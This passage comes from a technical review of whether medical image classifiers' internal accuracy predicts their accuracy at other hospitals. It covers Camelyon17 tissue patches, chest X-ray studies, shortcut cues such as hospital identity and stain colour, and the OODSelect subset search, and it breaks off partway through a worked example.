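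The ID patches come from the same slides as the training patches. Neighbouring patches on a slide share two thirds of their pixels, so an ID patch may show mostly tissue that is already in the training set. ID accuracy on this dataset therefore measures how well a model classifies more tissue from its training slides, which is probably easier than classifying a new patient's slide from the same hospital. Koh and colleagues provide no separate ID test set because, they argue, nobody in practice would have labels for a random sample of a slide's patches but not for the rest.

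Other papers split the same hospitals differently. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes training on two of the three training hospitals and using the third for the in-distribution (ID) results. This report treats the score from that third hospital as external, so it does not belong on the same axis as an ID score from the original split.

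### One network, ten seeds

Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. They also tried three methods meant to make networks more robust. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the mean and covariance of the network's features, IRM penalises features that would need a different final classifier at each hospital, and Group DRO concentrates on the training hospital with the highest loss. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the ten seeds in parentheses.

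| Tested on | Standard | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 93.2 (5.2) | 93.7 (5.2) | 95.4 (3.6) | 91.6 (7.7) |
| Validation hospital | 84.9 (3.1) | 85.5 (2.2) | 86.2 (1.4) | 86.2 (1.4) |
| Test hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 59.5 (7.7) | 64.2 (8.1) |

If the 85,054 test patches were independent, the sampling error on an accuracy of 70% would be about 0.16 percentage points. The standard deviation between seeds is forty times as large. Accuracy varied less between runs at the validation hospital, partly because Koh and colleagues stopped each run at the epoch with the highest accuracy there.

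CORAL had the highest internal accuracy of the four methods and tied for the highest at the validation hospital, but it had the lowest at the test hospital, almost 11 points below standard training. With ten seeds per method, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A team choosing by internal accuracy would have picked the method that did worst at the test hospital, and a team choosing by accuracy at one outside hospital might have done the same.

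Koh and colleagues call this a subtle failure mode. Some seeds and settings produce models that do well both internally and externally, but the training and validation data do not show which ones. They ask for ten seeds in public leaderboard submissions on this dataset and three for the others.

### Harder tissue or unfamiliar tissue

A score of 70% at the test hospital could mean that its tissue is harder to classify regardless of the training data. An ID score from the training hospitals cannot rule this out because it comes from different tissue. The cleanest check would be to train on an equally large set of patches from the test hospital and evaluate on the same test slides, but ten slides are too few for that.

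Koh and colleagues used a less demanding version of the check. They moved one randomly chosen slide from the test hospital into the training set, retrained the network with ten seeds and tested it on the other nine slides. The slide held about 6% of the test patches and made up less than 2% of the enlarged training set. Accuracy on the nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

Adding one slide closed about half of the 22-point gap between ID accuracy and accuracy at the test hospital, so a large part of the gap must come from unfamiliar tissue. Koh and colleagues think the 82.9% probably understates what a network could reach with more slides from the test hospital. The remaining 10 points may reflect harder tissue, or the one slide may not have covered the variety of tissue at the hospital. Accuracy also varied more between seeds with the extra slide, as the standard deviation rose from 6.3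 to 9.8 points.

If the tissue were only harder to classify, all models would lose accuracy, and a trend line with a lower offset might still fit them. But unfamiliar staining can affect models very differently, depending on how much each relies on colour, so a single line may not fit them.

### Models with the same internal accuracy

Miller and colleagues trained many network architectures on Camelyon17-WILDS from scratch, along with simpler classifiers built on random features, and varied the random seeds. Among models with 95% in-distribution (ID) accuracy, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95%. To look for the cause of this variation, they changed one part of the training at a time. The table gives the R² of the fitted line in each case.

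| How the models were trained | R², single runs | R², averaged over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best accuracy at the validation hospital | not given | 0.46 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best ID validation accuracy | not given | 0.77 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned to convergence | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random colour changes to the training patches | 0.77 | 0.95 |

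Averaging over ten seeds shrinks the random part of each model's score by a factor of about three. If the seed were the only cause of the scatter, R² should have risen clearly, but it stayed at about 0.4. Besides the variation between seeds, architectures therefore differ at the test hospital in ways that their ID accuracy does not predict.

ImageNet pretraining weakened the correlation. This may be partly an artefact, because R² also falls when all the models have nearly the same ID accuracy, as fine-tuned networks often do. Still, ID accuracy barely predicted which of these pretrained networks would work at the test hospital. Miller and colleagues had no from-scratch line to compare the networks with, so they could not check whether pretraining had lifted them above it.

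Miller and colleagues found that it helped most to randomly alter the colours of the training patches, imitating the differences between laboratories. This raised average accuracy at the test hospital considerably and reduced the scatter, although single runs still fluctuated a lot. Averaging over seeds then gave an R² of 0.95. All of these models had fairly high ID accuracy, so Miller and colleagues caution that the trend may not extend to models with lower ID accuracy.

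The colour experiment also suggests why the scatter is so large. A network can learn to detect tumour from the shade of the stain or from the shape and arrangement of the cells. If both cues work on slides from the three training hospitals, which one the network learns can depend on its architecture or random seed. Researchers call such a task underspecified, because many different solutions fit the training data equally well. Only the shape cue is likely to keep working on slides from another laboratory. Random colour changes make shade unreliable during training, which pushes every network towards the shape cue.

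Stopping each run at its best ID accuracy also tightened the relation between ID and external accuracy, though Miller and colleagues do not establish why. Koh and colleagues found that their network did better when they stopped training based on accuracy at the validation hospital rather than ID accuracy. The training recipe that makes external accuracy most predictable may therefore not produce the highest external accuracy.

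### Ten slides behind 85,000 patches

Patches from one slide resemble each other because they share the same piece of tissue and the same staining. The test hospital contributed ten slides, with about 8,500 patches each. A network that handles one slide's colours badly can misclassify thousands of patches together. If only the slides were independent, the sampling error on an accuracy of 70% would be about 14 points, compared with 0.16 points if every patch were independent. The real figure lies between the two, and a confidence interval calculated from the number of patches is far too narrow.

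Miller and colleagues tested whether such repetition could disrupt a linear trend, using CIFAR-10 photographs instead of tissue. They reduced the task to telling aeroplanes from cats, picked a few test images from each class, and made randomly altered copies to bring the test set back to 10,000 images. With one or two originals per class, the line fitted very poorly. With 100 or 500 it fitted much better, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit much less, with an R² of 0.89 even with only two originals per class.

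A repetitive test set can thus scatter models around a line that a more varied test set would show clearly. This probably explains part of the scatter in Camelyon17-WILDS, but not all of it, because the networks trained with colour changes were tested on the same ten slides and fell close to a line. Repetition seems to magnify existing differences between networks.

### When higher internal accuracy goes with lower external accuracy

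Improving a model's performance at the old hospital can also make it worse at a new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this pattern in Camelyon17-WILDS. They used ten DenseNet networks that the WILDS team had trained with different seeds. They call these networks pretrained, but the networks had been trained only on Camelyon17. For each network, they froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer from random weights, with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers in total.

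These classifiers had very similar ID accuracies, so Teney and colleagues also used a method that forces variety. It trains 24 last layers at once on the same frozen features *h* and adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x} \sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h)$$

The gradient of classifier *gᵢ* shows which features most affect its output. The product of two gradients is large when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features, so the penalty pushes the 24 classifiers to rely on different ones. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10 because that gave a wide range of ID accuracies. Repeating the 1,000 runs with this method produced 24,000 more classifiers.

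For almost all of the ten networks, ordinary classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the test hospital. This trend appeared across different numbers of epochs, while changing the seed of the last layer made little difference. The trend was clearer among the varied classifiers, whose external accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. This pattern was faint for some networks, and Teney and colleagues had to enlarge some plots to see it.

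Common research practice can hide such a pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks in one plot, the downward trends disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying external accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had found the same vertical pattern in a large study of fine-tuned networks and reported seeing no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Keeping only the model version with the best ID accuracy has a similar effect, because it discards versions that did slightly worse internally and better externally, leaving no evidence that they existed.

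The pattern occurs only if some feature predicts the label at the training hospitals but becomes misleading, or much noisier, at the new one. Teney and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, where adding such a feature always lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error if the feature's noise changes enough between the two sources.

A small example with their setup shows where the threshold lies. Suppose a reliable tissue feature *t* predicts the target *y* with an error of variance 1. Stain colour *c* equals *y* plus noise, which has variance *v* at a given hospital. The best linear predictor at the training hospitals is (1 − *b*)*t* + *bc*, with *b* = 1/(1 + *v*₍ID₎). Its mean squared error at a hospital with noise variance *v* is

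$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 v$$

A model that ignores colour has an error of 1 at every hospital. If *v* is 0.25 at the training hospitals, then *b* is 0.8 and using colour cuts the internal error to 0.20. At a new hospital where *v* is 1, the error is 0.68, so using colour improves both internal and external performance. At a hospital where *v* is 4, the error is 2.6, which is worse than ignoring colour. Using colour and ignoring it give the same error when the new hospital's *v* is 1 + 2*v*₍ID₎, which is 1.5 here. The same cue can therefore make internal and external performance positively related under a mild shift and inversely related under a severe one. Teney and colleagues propose the same progression for real datasets, from a positive relation to no clear pattern to an inverse relation, and describe it as informal.

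The evidence from Camelyon17-WILDS has some weaknesses. Most of the visible pattern comes from last layers trained to be unlike each other, which no hospital would use, and the ordinary classifiers differ only slightly in ID accuracy. The ID patches also come from the training slides, so the highest ID scores may partly reflect a close fit to those 30 slides. Near-identical frames in the wildlife dataset similarly produced high ID scores that predicted little about OOD accuracy. An ID test on other slides from the same three hospitals might show a weaker trade-off.

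Teney and colleagues also trained standard models on five other datasets, with ten seeds each and without the variety-forcing method, and found inverse relations to differing extents in four. On the only medical dataset of the five, where models use hospital records to predict whether a patient will soon be readmitted, ID and OOD performance mostly rose together. They say it is difficult to estimate how common trade-offs are.

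Later work has supported the view that the relation between internal and external accuracy need not be linear. In an updated version of their paper, Teney and colleagues note that Naganuma and colleagues tried a wider range of training settings and found more varied relations. Researchers have also used a method called OODSelect to identify subsets of Camelyon17 on which higher internal accuracy goes with lower external accuracy. The trade-off is not inherent to the task, since the leading methods on the WILDS leaderboard, which build in extra knowledge of the task, exceed both the highest internal accuracy and the highest external accuracy that Teney and colleagues obtained.

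### Effective robustness without a line

One can fit a line to the Camelyon17-WILDS scores and compute effective robustness from it, but the result means little. Suppose the line predicts 75% accuracy at the test hospital for a model with 95% ID accuracy. The models that Miller and colleagues trained from scratch would then have effective robustness anywhere from −25 to +20 points. A pretrained network that scored 85% would have an effective robustness of +10 points, but some networks trained from scratch score higher.

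Relative robustness compares a pretrained network directly with its from-scratch counterpart, so it needs no fitted line, but it does need many training runs. Koh and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.4 points between seeds. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two networks trained the same way with different seeds would differ by more than 9 points about one time in three. With ten seeds per method, the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to 2.9 points. Detecting a true improvement of 5 points four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, would take about 26 seeds per method.

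An external validation usually tests one trained network, often at only one or two hospitals. The choice of hospital can matter as much as the seed. The standard WILDS networks lost 8 points at the validation hospital and 23 at the test hospital, so two teams with the same network could report either figure, depending on which hospital shared its slides. A good score at one outside hospital may reflect a lucky seed, a familiar stain or real robustness, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

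Labelled tissue from the new hospital is more informative. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), another paper led by Teney, describes retraining only the final classifier on a frozen WILDS network in many ways. The resulting models varied more in accuracy than fully retrained networks with different seeds. In a few experiments, the researchers set aside 1% of the test hospital's patches, fewer than 1,000, and compared each model's accuracy on them with its accuracy at that hospital overall. The correlation was 0.9987, so labelling a few hundred patches would have been enough to choose the best model for those slides. Because the sample came from the same ten slides as the other patches, the experiment does not show whether the chosen model would also be the best on the next patient's slide.

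## Chest X-ray classifiers tested at other hospitals

Several hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays, which allow a larger test of accuracy on the line than the fifty tissue slides in Camelyon17-WILDS. The best-known public collections are MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and PadChest from Spain. Software extracted most of their labels from radiologists' written reports. A team can train a classifier on one collection and test it on the others without gathering any scans.

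### 3,456 networks from one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, all starting from ImageNet weights (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024). Each network made a yes-or-no prediction for one of four labels: no abnormality, fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).

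Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to study fairness, so they combined each question with four ways of grouping patients: by age, sex, race, and sex and race together. For each of these 16 combinations, they trained 216 networks, using six training algorithms, 12 hyperparameter settings and three random seeds. One algorithm was standard training. The others rebalanced the patient groups, tried to remove group information from the network's features, or averaged the network's weights over the course of training.

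Yang and colleagues then ran the unchanged networks on a merged test set of X-rays from CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, PadChest, SIIM (a pneumothorax dataset) and VinDr (a Vietnamese dataset). In all 16 combinations, networks with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR tended to have a higher one on the merged set, and they describe the correlation as high. Their preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), reports the same pattern. Networks with an internal AUROC within 5% of the best standard network's performed satisfactorily on the external data.

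For a developer who has only internal data, the chest X-ray results are much more encouraging than those on Camelyon17-WILDS, where internal accuracy barely predicted external accuracy among networks pretrained on ImageNet. Choosing the chest X-ray network with the best internal AUROC seems sensible, at least among networks of this kind.

### How much the correlation establishes

Yang and colleagues give no values for these correlations in their text, and no slopes or offsets. A correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a line, but not where the line is. External AUROC could be 0.02 below internal AUROC on one task and 0.15 below it on another, with the same correlation on both. Computing a network's effective robustness would require the line's slope and offset.

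A wide range of internal scores may also account for part of the high correlation, as in the CIFAR-10.2 fit by Shi and colleagues. Random hyperparameter searches usually produce some poor networks, and Yang and colleagues excluded networks with a validation AUROC below 0.7 from a separate analysis.

Each correlation was also computed from fewer points than there were networks. Yang and colleagues report one fairness correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.0044, which implies a sample of about 30 points. Another, 0.98 with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻³⁶, implies about 50. They may have averaged over seeds or filtered the networks first. If they used the same points for the AUROC correlations, each of those was computed from a few dozen points instead of 216.

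Merging the external datasets creates a different problem because their disease rates differ. Pneumothorax appears in 28.4% of the SIIM images, 8.7% of CheXpert's and 0.3% of PadChest's. Based on the image counts and disease rates that Yang and colleagues list, a classifier that ranked images only by their source dataset would get an AUROC of about 0.72 on pneumothorax. A network trained only in Boston cannot learn these rates, but if it tended to score one dataset's images higher, its external AUROC would still move up or down. The merged AUROC therefore combines how well a network ranks patients within a hospital with how it ranks patients from different hospitals against each other. It also cannot show whether each of the five datasets has its own line.

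All the networks have the same architecture and the same starting point, which is the study's biggest limitation for the question of pretraining. The study shows a trend among DenseNets pretrained on ImageNet, but it includes no networks trained from scratch, so it can't show whether ImageNet pretraining lifted the DenseNets above the from-scratch baseline. It also includes no networks pretrained on medical images, or newer ones such as DINOv3, to compare with the trend. A correlation over a whole test set can hide groups of X-rays on which it reverses, as a later analysis of 1,800 chest X-ray models found.

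### Fairness did not follow the trend

A classifier can have the same AUROC at two hospitals but make errors on different kinds of patients. Yang and colleagues measured fairness as the difference between two patient groups in the rate of the more harmful error. For the three diseases, this rate is the share of patients with the disease whom the network misses. For the "no abnormality" task, it is the share of patients with an abnormality whom the network calls healthy.

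Unlike AUROC, these gaps did not carry over reliably. For effusion, with groups defined by age, the correlation between internal and external gaps was 0.98. For pneumothorax, with groups defined by sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 for three more.

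In one example, they trained a network on CheXpert, from Stanford, to recognise X-rays without abnormalities and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. At Stanford, its rates of wrongly calling a patient healthy were about equal for women and men. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The gap at a new hospital equals the gap at the old one plus the difference between the two groups' increases in error rate, and internal data contain no direct information about that difference.

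This may explain why AUROC transferred and fairness did not. A fairness gap is a small difference between two groups' error rates, so scatter that hardly affects AUROC can greatly change the gap. If performance also falls more steeply for one group than the other, a network can improve for both groups and still become less fair at the new hospital.

Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a fair network using only internal data, across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and patient grouping. Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller external fairness gaps than choosing the one with the smallest internal gap. A developer who selects on internal AUROC may therefore get a network that ranks patients well at other hospitals, but would still have to check there how its errors are distributed across patient groups.

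### A pneumonia model that could recognise the hospital

An older study shows how internal performance can rise for a reason that does not apply at other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network of hospitals. They trained DenseNet-121 networks, also pretrained on ImageNet, on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept Indiana as the external test. The table shows the AUROC for pneumonia.

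| Trained on | Internal test | NIH images | Mount Sinai images | Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on a pooled test set from the same two hospitals. But within each hospital, it performed about the same as the network trained on that hospital alone: 0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and 0.733 against 0.750 at the NIH.

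This happens because AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and in the pooled test the two can come from different hospitals. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of NIH X-rays. These rates and the sizes of the test sets give a rough estimate of how often each kind of pair occurs.

| Pneumonia case from | Patient without pneumonia from | Share of pairs | AUROC of the network trained on both |
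|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | *x* |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | 0.733 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | *y* |

The pooled AUROC is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares:

$$0.931 \approx 0.73\,x + 0.18 \times 0.805 + 0.07 \times 0.733 + 0.02\,y$$

Even if *y* were 1, *x* would have to be about 0.98. So the network must have ranked almost every Mount Sinai pneumonia case above almost every NIH patient without pneumonia, although it ranked patients within each hospital only moderately well.

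The classifier could score well on the pooled test by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right. The marker was not essential, since most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

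This advantage disappears in Indiana, where all the X-rays come from one source. Identifying the source can't help separate sick patients from healthy ones there, so the network can rely only on its ability to rank patients within a hospital. Its AUROC in Indiana was 0.815, close to its 0.805 within Mount Sinai. Most of the drop from 0.931 therefore occurred because that internal score was inflated.

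The effect would be large for a screening tool. Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases. It then wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test set and 77% in Indiana.

Training on data from both hospitals may have helped. The network trained on both had the highest AUROC in Indiana, but only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The other two networks' AUROCs fall inside that interval or just below it. The three networks' Indiana scores rise with their internal scores, but plotting them together would be misleading because each internal score comes from a different test set.

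### Making the shortcut stronger

Zech and colleagues also tested whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem. They drew five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. An earlier version of the paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives the full results.

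| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

The network did equally well internally and in Indiana when the rates were equal, but when they were unequal, its internal AUROC rose and its Indiana AUROC fell. The five networks' order in Indiana is the reverse of their internal order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The Indiana intervals are wide and overlap, so it is uncertain how far the AUROC fell there.

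In this experiment, the hospital cue inflated the internal score and also seems to have hurt external performance. The networks with the strongest cue were worse at finding pneumonia in Indiana than the network with no cue, whereas in the first experiment the pooled network did about as well within each hospital as the networks trained on a single hospital. A plausible reason is that once the hospital predicts most of the labels, learning what pneumonia looks like reduces the training loss less. The network's score for an Indiana patient then depends partly on whether the image resembles those from the hospital with more pneumonia.

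These results are compatible with the trend that Yang and colleagues found. They trained all their networks on images from one hospital and used the same internal test set, so differences in disease rates between training hospitals could not make some networks score higher than others. Images from a single hospital can still contain cues linked to disease rates. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward, which used different manufacturers' scanners. Pneumonia rates in the two were 32.8% and 41.1%.

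Some misleading cues can go undetected in external validation. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube often appears in NIH images labelled as pneumothorax. A network that learned to detect the tube could score well at any hospital that treats patients the same way, but it would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. For pneumothorax, part of any agreement between internal and external AUROC could therefore come from a cue that the hospitals share.

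### Seven architectures on four datasets

Yang and colleagues varied the training of one architecture, whereas Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven convolutional architectures on each of the four large public datasets and tested every network on all four. The networks classified six categories, including pneumonia, lung cancer and "no finding", and the reported AUROC is the average over the six. For each training dataset, the next table compares the architecture with the highest internal AUROC to the one that did best on the external dataset.

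| Trained on | Best internally (AUROC) | Tested on | Its external AUROC (place among seven) | Best externally (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | DenseNet161 (0.848) | MIMIC-CXR | 0.561 (7th) | ConvNeXt-S (0.696) |
| | | ChestX-ray14 | 0.550 (4th) | ResNet101 (0.613) |
| | | PadChest | 0.766 (3rd) | ResNet101 (0.880) |
| MIMIC-CXR | EfficientNetV2-S (0.893) | CheXpert | 0.510 (4th) | ConvNeXt-B (0.582) |
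| | | ChestX-ray14 | 0.475 (7th) | ConvNeXt-B (0.741) |
| | | PadChest | 0.725 (3rd) | ResNet101 (0.860) |
| ChestX-ray14 | DenseNet161 (0.921) | CheXpert | 0.516 (4th) | ResNet50 (0.538) |
| | | MIMIC-CXR | 0.652 (3rd) | EfficientNetV2-S (0.685) |
| | | PadChest | 0.723 (7th) | ResNet101 (0.895) |
| PadChest | DenseNet161 (0.944) | CheXpert | 0.646 (1st) | DenseNet161 (0.646) |
| | | MIMIC-CXR | 0.578 (2nd) | ResNet50 (0.681) |
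| | | ChestX-ray14 | 0.814 (3rd) | ResNet50 (0.830) |

The architecture with the highest internal AUROC also ranked first externally in one of twelve tests, about as often as expected if the external order were random. It ranked last externally in three tests, and in three the architecture with the lowest internal AUROC ranked first externally. A higher internal rank was associated with a lower external rank in all six tests of networks trained on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, but with a higher external rank in all three tests of networks trained on PadChest.

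This is evidence against a single line for chest X-rays, but it is weaker than the number of networks suggests. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network with only one random seed. The internal differences are also often tiny. On PadChest, five of the seven architectures had an internal AUROC between 0.941 and 0.944, so their internal order is close to arbitrary.

The external scores are also surprisingly low, with 31 of the 84 AUROCs below 0.55. Zech and colleagues' single-hospital networks used an older architecture, but their pneumonia AUROCs dropped less and never fell below 0.695. Some of the gap may come from the data. Rafferty and Rajan kept only one X-ray view and removed some images from the more common classes, which left between 14,180 and 35,892 images per dataset to split into training, validation and test sets. PadChest had only 48 images with pneumothorax, so its test set would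 contain about five, yet the pneumothorax result makes up a sixth of the average.

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the loss in performance depends more on the pair of datasets than on the choice of architecture. This fits the tests on CheXpert, where no network trained elsewhere exceeded an AUROC of 0.646. It fits the tests on PadChest less well, because among networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, ResNet101 had an AUROC of 0.860 there, while the closely related ResNeXt101 had 0.485. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether such a difference comes from the architecture or from the random seed, as differences on the tissue slides often did.

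Until someone repeats the comparison with several seeds, the evidence best supports the view that internal AUROC predicts external AUROC among differently tuned versions of one pretrained network. We do not know whether it does so across architectures, so a small lead in internal AUROC is not a reliable basis for choosing between a DenseNet and a ConvNeXt.

Even a reliable trend in AUROC would not show whether a network's decision thresholds still work at another hospital. Rafferty and Rajan chose thresholds on each network's own validation data and kept them fixed at the other hospitals, as often happens in real deployments. The ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 still had an AUROC of 0.664 on MIMIC-CXR, so it ranked patients better than chance. With its original thresholds, it had an average sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001, so it flagged almost every image for every condition.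 The new hospital would have to reset the thresholds on its own labelled cases to get usable decisions from such a network.

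## X-rays on which higher internal accuracy goes with lower external accuracy

The trend that Yang and colleagues found among chest X-ray networks is an average over tens of thousands of external images. Networks could follow such a trend closely and still get worse at reading some of the images as they improve, as long as they gain more on the rest. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched 71,433 X-rays from an external hospital for such images. They found 55,000 on which networks with higher internal accuracy tended to have lower external accuracy, even though the trend over all 71,433 was strongly positive.

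They take this as a sign of shortcuts, which are features that predict the label at the training hospitals for reasons other than the disease. Many researchers treat accuracy on the line, where external accuracy rises with internal accuracy, as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that this correlation "is often" an artefact of averaging over mixed images, but softened this to "can be" in the published abstract.

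### How OODSelect chooses the images

The chest X-ray experiment used 1,800 networks trained to answer whether an X-ray shows any condition from a predefined list. The training images came from CheXpert, the NIH collection, PadChest and VinDr, and the external images came from MIMIC-CXR in Boston. The networks ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 design, to vision transformers. Some started from random weights and others from pretrained ones, and the training settings also varied.

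The selection method, OODSelect, starts from a large matrix *Z* with one row per network and one column per external X-ray. The entry *Zᵢⱼ* is 1 if network *i* classified X-ray *j* correctly and 0 if it did not. A second list *s* has one entry per X-ray, 1 for images in the subset and 0 for the others. Network *i*'s accuracy on the subset is then

$$\mathrm{acc}_i(s) = \frac{\sum_j s_j Z_{ij}}{\sum_j s_j}$$

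The aim is to find the subset of external X-rays, of a fixed size *S*, on which the networks' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their internal accuracy after the probit transform. Only the choice of external images changes, so the networks and their internal accuracies stay the same.

There are far too many subsets of 55,000 images to try them all. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each *sⱼ* take any value between 0 and 1, which makes it possible to improve the whole list gradually with the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks. A penalty keeps the total close to *S*:

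$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^d}\; \mathrm{corr}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{ID}),\, \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}(s))\Big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

This search can get stuck before it reaches the best subset. It can also fail to find a subset with a negative correlation, because there may not be one.

An optimiser with 71,433 images to choose from could easily find some that the better networks happened to misclassify. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues split the networks at random. They used 60% to choose the images, 20% to pick the best version of the selection, and the remaining 20%, about 360 networks, to measure the correlation they report.

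### The chest X-ray result

The table shows correlations between internal and external accuracy for subsets of different sizes. The two controls are random subsets and the images the networks misclassified most often.

| X-rays in the subset | Chosen by OODSelect | OODSelect, rank correlation | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | −0.87 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | −0.98 | −0.96 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
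| 30,000 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | −0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 (all) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The headline subset has 55,000 images because Salaudeen and colleagues looked for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Their figures for it vary slightly, with its share of the external images given as 77% in one place and 75% in the dataset summary. The correlation is −0.60 on the subset and 0.86 overall in a main-text plot, but −0.46 (standard error 0.14) and 0.85 in the detailed results, which the table above uses.

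The smaller subsets are stronger evidence than the headline one. On 30,000 X-rays, 42% of the external set, the held-out networks' accuracy ranking was almost exactly the reverse of their internal ranking. On 55,000, the inverse relationship was weak, and it disappeared when 5,000 more images were added.

### Two hospitals from Camelyon17

Salaudeen and colleagues ran the same search on the tissue patches of Camelyon17, with 944 models and two hospitals that supplied no training data (129,838 and 146,722 patches). Neither count matches either of the hospitals that the WILDS benchmark holds out, so these are presumably two of the three that WILDS normally uses for training. The results therefore do not belong on the same plot as those of Miller and colleagues.

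At the first hospital, the correlation over all patches was 0.99. The largest reversed subset had 35,000 patches, about a quarter of the total, with a correlation of −0.54. At the second hospital, the correlation over all patches was 0.80. The largest reversed subset had 60,000 patches, about 40% of the total, with a correlation of −0.62.

The second result is weaker than it looks. A few extreme models can strongly affect an ordinary correlation, so Salaudeen and colleagues also computed rank correlations, which use only the models' order. The two kinds of correlation agree for chest X-rays. For the 60,000 patches, however, the rank correlation is +0.28, so models that ranked higher internally still tended to rank higher on this subset. The largest subset at that hospital with a rank correlation below −0.3 has 15,000 patches, or 10% of the hospital's total.

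The search also gave inconsistent results on these slides. At the first hospital, the correlation was −0.91 for 1,000 patches and −0.99 for 5,000, but +0.07 for 2,500. A better search would probably have found a reversed subset of 2,500 as well, so some of the reported sizes may be too small.

They also searched four datasets without medical images. The reversed subsets covered about half of a collection of online comments, between a quarter and a third of each of two photograph collections, and 6% of a set of sketches.

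### What a reversed subset does and does not show

A subset on which the stronger network does worse can include most of the external images, even if the stronger network misses only a few that the weaker one gets right. Suppose two networks read 1,000 external X-rays, and the stronger one gets 800 right and the weaker one 650.

| X-rays classified correctly by | All X-rays | Chosen subset |
|---|---|---|
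| Both networks | 550 | 550 |
| Only the stronger network | 250 | 99 |
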